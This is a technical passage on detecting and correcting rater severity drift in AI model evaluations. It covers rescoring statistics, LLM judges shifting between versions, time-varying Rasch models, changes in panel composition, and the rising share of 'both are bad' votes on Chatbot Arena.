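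For answers originally scored k, x̄ is the average second score from March, y̅ is the average score from September, and s is the standard error of the difference between them. The weight w is the share of all March answers that scored k. If the scoring has not changed, E roughly follows a standard normal distribution.

For the harsher panel, the differences are 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 among accepted answers and 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 among rejected ones. The numerator is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12, the true 12-point fall. If two March raters had scored 200 answers, E would be about 2.3, so the analyst would detect the change the paired test missed. For the unchanged panel, both differences are zero.

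In simulations by Donoghue and Sgammato, this statistic raised a false alarm only about 2% of the time, regardless of how they selected the answers. It detected real changes 79% of the time on average across samples of 50 to 1,000 answers. The paired t-test controlled false alarms well only when the sample contained each score in the same proportion as the original round.

An analyst without second scores from March can weight the rescored answers to match the original proportions. The average and the agreement rate then have the correct expected values, but Donoghue and colleagues caution that the usual significance tests may still be wrong.

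None of this affected the honesty evaluation, because the panel rescored all 200 old answers. A random sample would also have avoided the problem. But if the organiser had rescored a batch with a disproportionate share of rejected answers and compared its raw acceptance rate with version 2's, version 1 would have looked worse than it was, and a real decline from version 1 to version 2 could have looked like an improvement.

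### Language models as raters

Rescoring is much cheaper when the rater is a language model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 student essays, repeating each scoring at least three times, for about $460. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions. Sunkavalli measured how much scores changed between the two versions in each pair, using 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school examination, which are scored from 0 to 1,000.

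| Change of rater | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Their direction was unpredictable even within one model family. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next. An evaluator who replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 without rescoring anything would have seen the average fall by 133 points, even though the essays had not changed.

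Sunkavalli then tested how many essays an evaluator would need to rescore to detect each shift. With 20 essays scored by both versions, a paired t-test detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. The essays were chosen at random, which avoided the problem of selecting by score. An evaluator who repeats such a test every month has to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm.

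Twenty answers will not be enough for human panels that only accept or reject. In the honesty evaluation, the acceptance rate for the old answers fell by 8.5 percentage points. If a quarter of the individual verdicts changed between rounds, the standard error with 20 rescored answers would be about 11 points, which is larger than that shift. Sunkavalli's test worked with so few essays because each had a score out of 1,000, averaged over three attempts, and most of the shifts were large.

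Monitoring agreement with human scores was less efficient than rescoring. It had a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point shift with 20 essays and a 93% chance with 50. It also requires human scores and shows neither the direction nor the size of the shift. Rescoring needs only the stored essays and the old version's scores, so it still works after a provider withdraws the old version. Sonnet 4's provider withdrew it during the study, but Sunkavalli could still compare its saved scores with Sonnet 4.5's.

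Detecting a shift is easier than repairing the scores. Sunkavalli calibrated each model on 100 human-scored essays by subtracting the difference between the model's average score and the human average. Calibrating Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 separately reduced the false decline from 133 points to 0.1 on average. A single calibration would usually leave an error within 13 points, so 100 essays are enough to compare averages across such an update.

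Subtracting a constant improved the scores of individual essays much less. The typical difference between a model's score and the human score fell only from 191 points to 160, and just ten essays were enough to reduce it to 167. The remaining difference came from disagreement about which essays were better, which subtracting a constant cannot fix because it doesn't change the order of the essays.

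The remaining disagreement matters when a score has to clear a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite initially failed 56% of all the essays despite passing human scores. Calibration reduced this to 10%, but another 16% now passed despite failing human scores, so the model and the human scorers still disagreed on 26% of the essays. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that published only one set of scores per essay, so some of this disagreement may be due to human error.

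### What rescoring can miss

Human raters may recognise old answers and repeat their earlier verdicts, which hides some of the panel's shift. Suppose this happens with a fifth of the old answers in the honesty evaluation. The panel then accepts 66.3% of them instead of 64.6%, so its estimated shift falls from 0.40 to 0.32 logits and the model's apparent decline grows from 0.11 to 0.19. The organiser can largely prevent this by giving each old answer to raters who have not seen it before. Only two of the ten raters judged each answer in March, so eight are available for each one.

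Raters may also judge old answers against newer ones. If version 2 writes fuller answers, version 1's may start to look thin to raters who would have accepted them on their own. Mixing the versions keeps the conditions equal for both, but it can exaggerate the difference between them. Showing raters one answer at a time, and never two answers to the same prompt in a row, gives them less opportunity to compare. Blinding can also fail, since a model's style or an outdated reference may reveal which version wrote an answer.

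Some answers become wrong with time. If a prompt asks who leads a country and the leader changes in June, a correct answer from March is false by September. A rater who rejects it is applying the same standard as before, but the analysis will count the rejection as greater severity and make version 2 look better by comparison. The organiser can exclude such prompts, or ask raters to judge each answer by the facts at the time it was written if the dates do not reveal which version wrote it.

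The hardest problem is rater drift that affects only a kind of answer missing from the stored sample. Suppose version 2 adds long lists of caveats, which version 1 never did, and the raters have grown impatient with caveats since March. They still score version 1's answers as before, so rescoring shows no shift and the analyst attributes the whole fall in scores to the model.

Sunkavalli's results show that severity can transfer poorly between kinds of material. The language models' severity relative to human scorers shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations from the Brazilian essays to a set of English ones. The two sets differed in language, subject and rubric, so the cause of the shift is unclear. But just asking for one overall score on the Brazilian essays, instead of separate scores on five criteria, moved severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations.

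An evaluator can reduce this risk by storing answers from several models with different styles. If another model was already writing long caveats in March, rescoring its answers can show whether the panel has become harsher towards long caveats.

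## Models in which severity changes over time

Rescoring measures the panel's total shift in severity between two rounds, but not how severity changed in between. Severity can also change within a round if scoring takes several days. Analysts can track these changes by adding time to the many-facet Rasch model.

### From a shared shift to separate severities

The simplest version adds one term for each period, which may be an hour, a day or a whole round:

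$$\log\frac{P_{nirtk}}{P_{nirt(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_r-\kappa_t-\tau_k .$$

Here κ is the shift in severity that all raters share in period t, and it is set to zero in the first period. If κ is 0.40 in the second period, the analyst treats every rater as 0.40 logits harsher than in the first. All the ratings in a period contribute to κ, so the estimate is fairly precise. But if five of ten raters become 0.40 logits harsher and the other five become 0.40 logits more lenient, κ stays near zero and the analyst sees no drift.

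The next version gives each rater a separate severity in each period:

$$\log\frac{P_{nirtk}}{P_{nirt(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_{rt}-\tau_k .$$

For ten raters and 12 monthly rounds, the first model has ten severities and 11 shifts to estimate, whereas the second has 120 severities. In the honesty evaluation, each rater gave only 40 ratings per round, so a single rater's severity in March has a standard error of about 0.36 logits, compared with 0.11 for the panel's average. With errors that large, many apparent changes in individual raters would be noise.

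Raters' severity does change in practice. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, describes an earlier study of a large examination in which trained raters' severity differed on each of seven scoring days. Park also followed individual raters month by month in a teacher certification test and a high-school writing test, and found changes in both. In Park's simulations, changes in severity had little effect on how accurately a model sorted essays into score levels. This is only partly reassuring for comparisons over time, because a small shift in severity can change the average score even if it moves few answers into the wrong level.

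### Uto's Markov model

The model with separate severities treats a rater's March and April values as unrelated. In practice, a rater who was harsh in March will probably be harsh in April. In the 2022 paper on severity drift, Uto builds this expectation into the prior distribution:

$$\rho_{r1}\sim N(0,1),\qquad \rho_{rt}\sim N(\rho_{r,t-1},\,\sigma_r^2)\ \text{ for } t>1 .$$

Each severity is drawn from a distribution centred on the rater's previous severity. This makes the sequence a Markov chain, in which the next value depends on the past only through the current value. Each rater has their own spread, σ, which is the typical size of their steps and is near zero for a steady rater and large for an erratic one.

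Suppose we know that a rater's severity in March was 0.20 logits. In April the rater gives only about 30 ratings, which on their own put severity at 0.80 with a standard error of 0.40. If σ is 0.20, the model weights each number by one over its squared uncertainty:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{April}}=\frac{0.20/0.20^2+0.80/0.40^2}{1/0.20^2+1/0.40^2}=\frac{5+5}{25+6.25}=0.32 .$$

The apparent jump of 0.60 logits shrinks to 0.12. The table shows how the result depends on σ and on the amount of data.

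| Spread σ | Standard error of April's own estimate | Combined estimate for April |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.68 |

Later ratings also affect estimates for earlier months. If σ is 0.20 and we learn that the rater's severity in May was 0.80, the first row's estimate for April rises from 0.32 to 0.53, because a real change in April now looks more plausible.

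This pull towards the previous value removes noise, but it also makes sudden changes look smaller than they are. If a training session in early April really made the rater 0.60 logits harsher, an analyst with 30 ratings and a σ of 0.20 would still estimate a change of 0.12.

Uto tested the model on simulated ratings of 100 to 500 examinees by five or ten raters over three or five periods. About 60% of the raters were stable and the rest drifted strongly. The table gives the typical errors, averaged over all conditions. The examinees' latent scores had a standard deviation of 1, and one unit on this scale equals 1.7 logits.

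| Raters scoring each performance | Error in severity, separate values | Error in severity, Markov prior | Error in latent score, separate values | Error in latent score, Markov prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.244 | 0.165 | 0.329 | 0.322 |
| 3 | 0.336 | 0.247 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| 2 | 0.401 | 0.277 | 0.569 | 0.552 |

The Markov prior reduced the error in severity by a quarter to a third, and the absolute gain was largest where the data were sparsest. Errors in the latent scores, which matter more to someone evaluating an AI model, fell by only 2% to 3%. The test also favoured the Markov prior, because Uto generated the data from a model with that prior.

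The analyst has to choose in advance how much drift to expect. Uto gives log σ a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 and recommends a mean of −2, which puts the median σ at 0.14. In one simulation with few raters per examinee, a mean of −5 flattened the estimates of real drift, while a mean of 0 made stable raters look unstable.

Uto then tried the model on real essays. Ten raters each scored 134 student essays over four days, about a quarter of them per day, on a five-point scale. Five more raters followed instructions to score in a distorted way, and three of them were told to change their severity from day to day. The table shows the estimates for those three and for two of the ordinary raters.

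| Rater | Instruction | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Become harsher | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 12 | Become more lenient | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| 13 | Alternate | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 4 | None | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| 9 | None | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 | 0.10 |

The estimates match the instructions. Rater 11 became harsher by 1.51 units, or about 2.6 logits. σ does not measure how far a rater has moved overall. Rater 4, who had no instruction to drift, moved back and forth and ended only 0.22 from the starting point, yet has a slightly higher σ than Rater 12, whose severity fell steadily by 0.76. An evaluator worried about long-term trends should therefore look at the severities as well as σ.

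Uto could separate severity from essay quality because each rater received the essays in a different random order. One rater might score an essay on the first day and another might score it on the fourth, so different days had essays in common.

Severity may be much less predictable between rounds that are months apart than over four days. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national writing examination from 2002 to 2014 and found that individual raters were not stable, which made it difficult, though not impossible, to predict one administration from the last. If a rater's severity changes in independent monthly steps with a σ of 0.10, the standard deviation of the total change after six months is 0.10 × √6, or about 0.24. An evaluator with irregular rounds should widen σ in this way for the longer gaps.

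### Effects of the previous answer

Severity can also change from one answer to the next, as when a rater who has just read an excellent answer judges an ordinary one harshly. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, include this effect. For a single criterion, their model is

$$\log\frac{P_{nrk}}{P_{nr(k-1)}}=\phi_{rt}(\theta_n-\rho_r-\eta_{rt}-\tau_{rk}),\qquad \eta_{rt}\sim N(b_r\,\theta_{\text{previous}},\,\omega_r^2).$$

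The index t is the answer's position in the rater's queue, and η is a temporary addition to the rater's severity. If b is 0.3 and the previous answer had a latent score of 2, the rater is on average 0.6 harsher towards the next one. If the previous answer had a latent score of −1, the rater is on average 0.3 more lenient. The spread of the remaining variation in severity from answer to answer is ω. The multiplier φ has the same role as α in the generalized model, but it follows a smooth curve over the queue to allow for practice and fatigue. The curve has the same shape for all raters.

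Mignemi and colleagues applied the model to 100 people who each smelled ten odours and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible each one was. The raters distinguished the odours better with practice. Relative to the average over the session, φ rose from 0.86 for the first odour to about 1.10 by the eighth or ninth, then fell to 1.05 for the tenth.

The evidence for an effect of the previous odour was weaker. Some raters had estimates of b above 1 or below −1, but their 95% intervals included zero. In a second data set, from a clinical examination of 30 dental students, the intervals included zero for all five examiners. Nobody had recorded the order in which those examiners worked, so Mignemi and colleagues used the order of the data file instead.

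They compared models using WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new ratings (lower is better). Adding the two sequence effects lowered WAIC by 14 points for the odours and 24 for the clinical examination. Letting a rater's severity vary between subjects and a subject's quality vary between criteria had already lowered it by about 1,500 and 1,060 points. In simulations with sequence effects, modelling them reduced the typical error in latent scores from 0.89 to 0.75 when those scores were normally distributed. In simulations without these effects, modelling them raised the error slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74.

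The model has no term for drift between rounds, and Mignemi and colleagues leave repeated evaluation of the same subjects to future work. But it shows why the order of answers matters. Suppose version 1's answers have a latent score of 1, version 2's have 0, and a rater with a b of 0.3 sees them alternately. The rater scores each version 2 answer 0.3 too low because it follows a version 1 answer, but scores version 1 answers accurately because the answers before them have a latent score of 0. The gap between the versions therefore appears to be 1.3 instead of 1.0. If the answers are shuffled, both versions follow the same mix of answers on average, so the gap stays at 1.0.

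### Indices for particular patterns of drift

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know which raters require attention. For severity, a simple index is the change divided by its standard error.

Other kinds of drift need other indices. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001) used simulated ratings to test indices for several patterns of drift in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*. The false alarm rate was close to the expected rate for every pattern, but the chance of detecting real drift varied widely.

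| Pattern | What changes during scoring | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy and recency | Severity | Useful, especially for moderate or large effects |
| Differential centrality and extremism | Use of the middle or ends of the scale | Useful, especially for moderate or large effects |
| Practice and fatigue | Accuracy | Better than 50% only for very large effects |

Fatigue is detected poorly, likely because a tired rater's scores may become more scattered without becoming higher or lower on average. If no raters are flagged for fatigue, an evaluator has learned little about whether they were tired.

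All these patterns, or close variants, occur in practice. *DRIFT happens, sometimes* reports primacy in five administrations of a 12-station clinical examination, where candidates scored earlier seemed to gain an advantage. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed the 2002 Advanced Placement examination in English literature, which American high-school students take for college credit. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly as scoring progressed, and others changed how they used the scale.

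An evaluator who checks every rater in every round should also expect false alarms. Ten raters in 12 rounds give 110 comparisons between successive rounds, so at a 5% false-alarm rate the evaluator would expect to flag five or six of them even if no rater had drifted.

### Contrasting results from classrooms and state tests

In classroom observations of 458 middle-school teachers, Casabianca and colleagues found only small trends in the quality of teaching but large rater drift. The drift was greatest in the raters' first days and continued through nearly two years of scoring.

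They could tell the two apart because the raters worked from recorded lessons, so the date of scoring could differ from the date of the lesson. A change in teaching follows the date of the lesson, and a change in severity follows the date of scoring. Suppose the average scores were as follows:

| | Scored in November | Scored in May |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from October | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Lessons from April | – | 4.0 |

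The October lessons scored 0.3 points lower in May than in November, so the raters had become harsher. Among the scores given in May, the April lessons averaged 0.1 points higher than the October ones, so the teaching had improved slightly. If the raters had scored every lesson a month after it took place, the analyst would have only the 4.2 for October and the 4.0 for April, which look like a decline in teaching. The delay has to vary because, with a constant delay, the lesson date and the scoring date always move together. Which lessons are scored late also has to be unrelated to their quality.

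By contrast, the 2019 study of a multi-state testing programme found that drift changed students' scores by less than one point. Researchers at the scoring company Measurement Incorporated analysed three successive administrations from 2016 to 2018. They compared raters' scores on benchmark responses with the scores experts had already given. Raters who scored lower than the experts were too severe, and the researchers could see whether this tendency grew from year to year. Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable, while raters became slightly harsher on short answers in English.

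The two results are compatible because the classroom study measured drift in the ratings, while the one-point figure is the net effect on a student's total score. Drift on some essay traits raised that total and drift on others lowered it. People also scored only some kinds of question in the state tests, which limited how far their drift could move the total. An honesty evaluation usually has no such limit, so the classroom result is a better guide to the risk from drift.

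Both studies had information beyond the usual sequence of new work and new ratings. One had lessons that raters scored after different delays, and the other had benchmark responses with fixed scores.

### When version and period coincide

Many AI evaluations have neither. If raters score version 1 only in March and version 2 only in September, none of the models above can separate a change in the AI model from a shift in severity across the whole panel. The estimated split between the two then depends on a constraint or, in a Bayesian model, on the prior.

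In the honesty evaluation, the drop was 0.51 logits. Suppose the organiser had collected so many ratings that this figure was exact. Let s with the subscript ρ be the typical change that the prior allows in the panel's average severity, and s with the subscript θ the typical change it allows in the AI model. If both priors are normal and centred on no change, the estimated shift in the panel is

$$0.51\times\frac{s_\rho^2}{s_\rho^2+s_\theta^2},$$

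and the rest of the drop goes to the AI model.

| Typical change allowed in the panel | Typical change allowed in the AI model | Panel harsher by | AI model worse by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

All three rows use the same ratings. The first row shows the result when ten raters are modeled as drifting independently, each with a σ of 0.20. Independent steps mostly cancel, so the panel's average typically moves by only 0.20/√10, or about 0.06. An analyst who adopts the Markov prior therefore assumes that a large shared drift is very unlikely, even though every rater is free to move.

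Uto's standard normal prior for the latent scores has the opposite effect. Applied to two versions of an AI model, it assumes that both give equally good answers on average, and this assumption gets stronger as the number of answers grows. With 200 answers per version and the same ten raters, Uto's model would attribute about 29% of an exactly known drop in scores to a change in the panel's severity. With 2,000 answers per version, that share would rise to about 80%, even though the extra answers contain no evidence about the raters' standards.

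An analyst can detect this problem by refitting the statistical model with different priors. If the estimated change in the AI model moves from −0.50 to −0.10, as it does in the table, the analyst cannot tell from the evaluation how much the AI model changed.

Time-varying models are much more useful for AI evaluation when the panel also rescores stored answers. If rescoring every month would cost too much, the Markov assumption can help estimate severity in the rounds between. Suppose stored answers show that the panel was 0.50 logits harsher in round 6 than in round 1, and the panel's average severity typically moves by 0.10 logits between rounds. Without any rescoring in between, the best estimate is that the panel was 0.20 logits harsher in round 3 than in round 1, two-fifths of the total shift, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. This works only if severity changed gradually. If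 the whole shift came from a training session between rounds 4 and 5, the panel was no harsher in round 3 than in round 1, and the correction would make that round's AI model look 0.20 logits better than it was.

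## Changes in who is on the panel

In the rescoring example, the panel was 0.40 logits harsher in September than in March. The same ten raters served both times, so the whole shift was drift. When a panel's membership also changes, part of such a shift can be a composition effect, the change in average severity due only to who is on the panel.

### Splitting a 0.40-logit shift

Suppose the panel has two groups of raters. In March, group A has an average severity of −0.32 logits and gives 60% of the ratings, while group B has an average severity of 0.48 and gives the other 40%. By September, group A's share has fallen to 30% and every rater has become 0.16 logits harsher.

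| | Group A | Group B | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60% at −0.32 | 40% at 0.48 | 0.00 |
| September shares, March severities | 30% at −0.32 | 70% at 0.48 | 0.24 |
| September | 30% at −0.16 | 70% at 0.64 | 0.40 |

The change in shares adds 0.24 and drift adds the other 0.16. With s for a rater's or group's share of the ratings, the general formula is

$$\bar\rho_2-\bar\rho_1=\sum_r (s_{r2}-s_{r1})\,\rho_{r1}+\sum_r s_{r2}\,(\rho_{r2}-\rho_{r1}).$$

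The first sum is the composition effect and the second is drift.

If the groups drift by different amounts, the split between composition and drift depends on whether the shares or the severities are changed first. If group A became 0.30 logits harsher and group B 0.10, changing the shares first, as in the table, still gives 0.24 for composition and 0.16 for drift. Changing the severities first gives 0.18 for composition and 0.22 for drift. The total is 0.40 either way, but an analyst who reports the split should state the order.

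Rescoring the old answers removes the whole 0.40, so comparing two versions of an AI model does not require separating drift from changes in the panel's composition. Separating them helps in deciding what to do about the panel, since retraining raters may reverse drift but will not restore group A's share. It also matters when nobody kept the old answers, because rescoring is then impossible. If several raters scored the same answers within a round, their ratings can be used to correct for composition, but not for drift that all raters share.

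In the study of the job-interview agent, Zhang and Esposito checked their correction against the scores of the one reviewer who had scored every batch. Her scores rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, close to the 0.102 estimated from all the scores after adjusting for reviewer severity. The raw average rose by only 0.002. Changes in the panel could not affect her scores, though any drift of her own would.

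### Stayers, leavers and newcomers

A new rater has no March severity to put into the formula, so the analyst has to infer one from other raters. Several comparisons can help if the raters judge stored answers or frozen models so that the material stays the same.

| Comparison | What the analyst learns | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The same rater in March and September | Drift among those who stayed | Whether practice or a general change in standards caused it |
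| September's newcomers against March's newcomers | Change in the standards people bring with them | Whether standards changed or the organiser recruited different kinds of people |
| Leavers against stayers, both in March | Effect of the departures on average severity | How the leavers would have rated in September |
| Newcomers against stayers, both in September | Current difference in severity | Whether practice or selection caused it |

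Suppose the raters who served in both March and September became 0.30 logits harsher, and September's newcomers are 0.20 logits harsher than March's newcomers were. If the organiser recruited from the same population both times, a general change in standards accounts for 0.20 of the returning raters' 0.30 logit change, and practice accounts for the other 0.10.

Departures can change the panel's average severity. If the raters who left gave 40% of the March ratings and were on average 0.50 logits more lenient than those who stayed, the panel becomes 0.20 logits harsher (0.4 × 0.50) before any replacements arrive.

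### Selective departure

Panels can shrink quickly. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in five sessions over about two weeks. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (Deng, Hillygus and colleagues, 2013) reports that an American election survey lost 36% of its panel in less than a year, and that researchers cannot tell from a panel's own data whether such losses have biased the results.

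Comparing stayers with themselves misrepresents the original panel's drift if drift affects who leaves. Suppose six of ten raters keep their standard and four become 0.40 logits harsher, for an average drift of 0.16 logits. If those four get frustrated with the model's answers and quit, the six who remain show no drift. That is correct for those six, but an analyst might use it to fill in the newcomers' missing March severities, assuming they would have been as harsh in March as they are now. The analyst could then attribute a general rise in standards to the change in who is on the panel.

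Choosing which raters stay by their severity estimates can also make them appear to drift. Suppose raters' true severities have a standard deviation of 0.36 logits, and each rater's March estimate has a standard error of the same size, as in the honesty evaluation. The organiser keeps the five of ten raters who looked most lenient. On average, their March estimates are about 0.38 logits below the original panel's average, but half of that gap is measurement error. In September, the same five will average only about 0.19 logits below the original panel's average, so they will seem to have become 0.19 logits harsher even though none of them changed. To avoid this, the organiser can use half of the March ratings to decide who stays and the other half to measure their starting severity.

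Survey researchers check for selective departure by drawing a new random sample from the original population, called a refreshment sample, and comparing it with the people who stayed. Okubo (2026) points out in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* that the standard methods assume that taking part does not change people's answers. Without that assumption, if 80% of a panel stays and nothing is known about why the others left, the estimated effect of taking part can lie anywhere in a range 0.70 standard deviations wide for a normally distributed outcome. If raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, that range is 0.35 logits wide, almost as large as the panel's whole shift of 0.40.

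An analyst can narrow this range by making an assumption about the raters who leave. One option is to use the stayers' first-round ratings. Suppose the stayers were 0.10 logits more lenient than the full panel in March and are 0.20 logits harsher than the newcomers in September. If the March difference would otherwise have persisted, taking part has made the stayers 0.30 logits harsher. Another option is to compare the stayers only with newcomers who later return for a second round. Okubo cites a 1970 result by Williams and Mallows showing that this does not remove the bias if the chance of responding depends on the quality under study and changes between rounds.

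### When reweighting helps

Reweighting keeps each group of raters' influence constant across rounds, even when its share of the ratings changes. In the two-group example, the analyst restores group A's share from 30% to 60% by doubling the weight of its September ratings and multiplying the weight of group B's by 0.57. The panel's average severity is then 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reweighting removes the composition effect of 0.24 and leaves the drift.

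The unequal weights make the average somewhat less precise. If the panel gave 400 ratings in September, the reweighted average is about as precise as an average of 280 equally weighted ratings.

Weighting works when the characteristic predicts severity and the raters within each group are comparable from round to round. Deng and colleagues express the same condition in terms of dropout, which must be random within each weighting group. They doubt that demographic variables alone are usually enough. Suppose the groups are two countries and the most lenient raters in country A leave, so that its average severity in September would be 0.00 instead of −0.32 even without drift. Weighting country A back to 60% still leaves a composition effect of 0.6 × 0.32, or about 0.19 logits, in the result. For raters who served in both rounds, a severity estimated from their own ratings is therefore a better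 basis for correction than their age or nationality.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

The 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues analysed allow several of these comparisons on a large scale. The votes covered 2,231 pairs of frozen models. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 model names that could refer to a changing product, then estimated

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt}=\alpha_p+\beta\,\text{Months}_t+\text{error},$$

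where the left-hand side is 1 if vote i on pair p at time t was "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. Each pair has its own baseline, α, which absorbs how good its two models are. The monthly change, β, therefore comes only from votes on the same pair at different times.

The estimate was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. A simpler check used the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

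The pace of the rise is less certain than its direction. About 92% of the votes date from 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that stayed in circulation for only about two months. Pairs that stayed for at least six months had a slower rise, of 1.10 points a month. Month-by-month estimates show a rise of 17.8 points from May 2023 to August 2024, or about 1.2 points a month.

A changing pool of voters cannot explain the rise of 1.90 points a month, because it was measured within the same identifier. When Chen and colleagues looked only at identifiers used to judge the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, with a standard error of 0.68 because only 11,642 votes qualified.

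First-time voters chose "both are bad" more often the later they arrived, by 1.25 points per month. That is about two-thirds of the rise within identifiers, so practice on the site is probably not the main cause. Practice may still contribute, since voters with at least ten earlier votes chose it 2.56 points more often than less experienced voters in the same month.

From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. These extra votes replaced votes for one of the two models, while the share of ties stayed flat. When voters did choose a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often throughout the period (a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13).

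### Other explanations for the rise

**Harder prompts.** *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that draws on the site were more likely for very easy prompts and for highly objective ones. But adjusting for the recorded features of the prompts hardly changed the trend, which was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts in single-turn conversations. One language model had labelled the difficulty of all the prompts after the fact, so the labels were consistent over time. Labels in Arena data are not always consistent. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the share of prompts labelled as instruction-following later dropped largely because the site switched to a stricter labelling model.

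Prompts could also have become harder in ways the labels don't record. Chen and colleagues calculated that unrecorded features would need to be 36 times as important as the recorded ones to explain the rise. This figure assumes that a full description of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes. If it explained 10%, the factor would drop to 2.7. The most direct check would use identical prompts. On prompts that recurred often, the rise was 1.61 points a month, with a standard error of 0.96, so it could be due to chance.

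Chen and colleagues checked the length of the frozen models' answers for signs of serving changes, such as new system prompts or output limits. Length was stable for only eight of the 40 models they checked. Pairs of these stable models still had a rise of 1.16 points a month. Serving changes may explain some of the gap between 1.16 and 1.71, but the stable models also faced different opponents in different months.

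The code for the voting page changed 56 times. Chen and colleagues estimated the trend using only the periods between these changes and found a rise of 1.03 points a month. At major redesigns, votes shifted by an average of 1.6 points in either direction, the same as on arbitrary dates. A larger shift would be expected if redesigns had caused the rise.

People can share a network address, so a rise within one identifier could reflect new people at the same office or university. Heavily shared addresses should be among the most active, but the trend was still 1.83 points a month without the busiest 1% of identifiers. Address sharing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise, though addresses shared by smaller households and offices remain in the data.

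The rise was positive in all 28 main robustness checks and statistically significant in all but the one with recurring prompts. Together with the results for returning and first-time voters, this is strong evidence that voters became harder to please. The largest remaining doubt is about unrecorded features of the prompts.

### Removing the shared drift

Chen and colleagues then tested whether other frozen models could serve as anchors for correcting the votes on a model. They took 18 frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each one, they used only pairs that did not include that model to estimate how "both are bad" votes changed from month to month. They subtracted those changes from the votes on the model's own pairs and measured the remaining trend.

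Suppose the share of "both are bad" ratings for a model rises from 15% to 22% over five months, while the share on other frozen pairs rises by 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points from the model's 7-point rise leaves a corrected rise of 1 point.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, at an average of 1.40 points a month. Afterwards, the average was 0.19, and only three still had a significant rise. The correction removed about 86% of the trend without using any of the votes it was correcting. Subtracting the same number of points from every model is reasonable here because the rise was similar for weak, middling and strong pairs.

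The correction would also have removed the effect of prompts becoming harder for all models equally. Its success therefore shows that the models shared a change, but is not further evidence that voters caused the change.

The votes end in August 2024. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Peter Gostev of Arena, gives later figures for matches between the site's top 25 models. Before reasoning models appeared, between 17% and 20% of votes in these matches were "Both are bad". That share fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, then to about 9%. The top 25 kept changing, so models may have improved faster than standards rose. Without votes on frozen pairs, these figures cannot show whether voters kept getting harsher.

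Visitors also vote on general quality rather than values. A visitor may reject two answers because the code does not run or the jokes are dull, which is little evidence of how strictly they would judge honesty. Paid raters with a written rubric may drift less than visitors who set their own standard. An evaluator should therefore measure drift in their own panel instead of using the rate of 1.71 points a month.

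### Absolute ratings and pairwise choices

An absolute rating depends on a standard that the rater has to remember, and that standard can become stricter or more lenient. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) cites an online platform where average ratings rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 stars in the three months after launch. A pairwise choice only requires the rater to decide which of two answers is better.

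Suppose raters in the honesty evaluation see one answer from each version and choose the more honest one. Arena's leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of winning equal the difference between two latent scores. If a rater is equally severe towards both answers, severity cancels:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=(\theta_2-\rho)-(\theta_1-\rho)=\theta_2-\theta_1 .$$

Rescoring gave an estimated difference of −0.11 logits, at which version 2 would win 47.3% of the choices whether the panel was lenient or harsh. Severity can change through shared drift or a composition effect without altering this percentage.

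The flat trend on Arena in 2024 fits this prediction, but the 2023 data fit it less well. In the first few months, when votes were few, the stronger model's share of wins fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, then partly recovered. Letting voters reject both answers may also weaken the cancellation, because a higher standard changes which matches produce a winner. Asking every rater to choose one answer avoids this problem.

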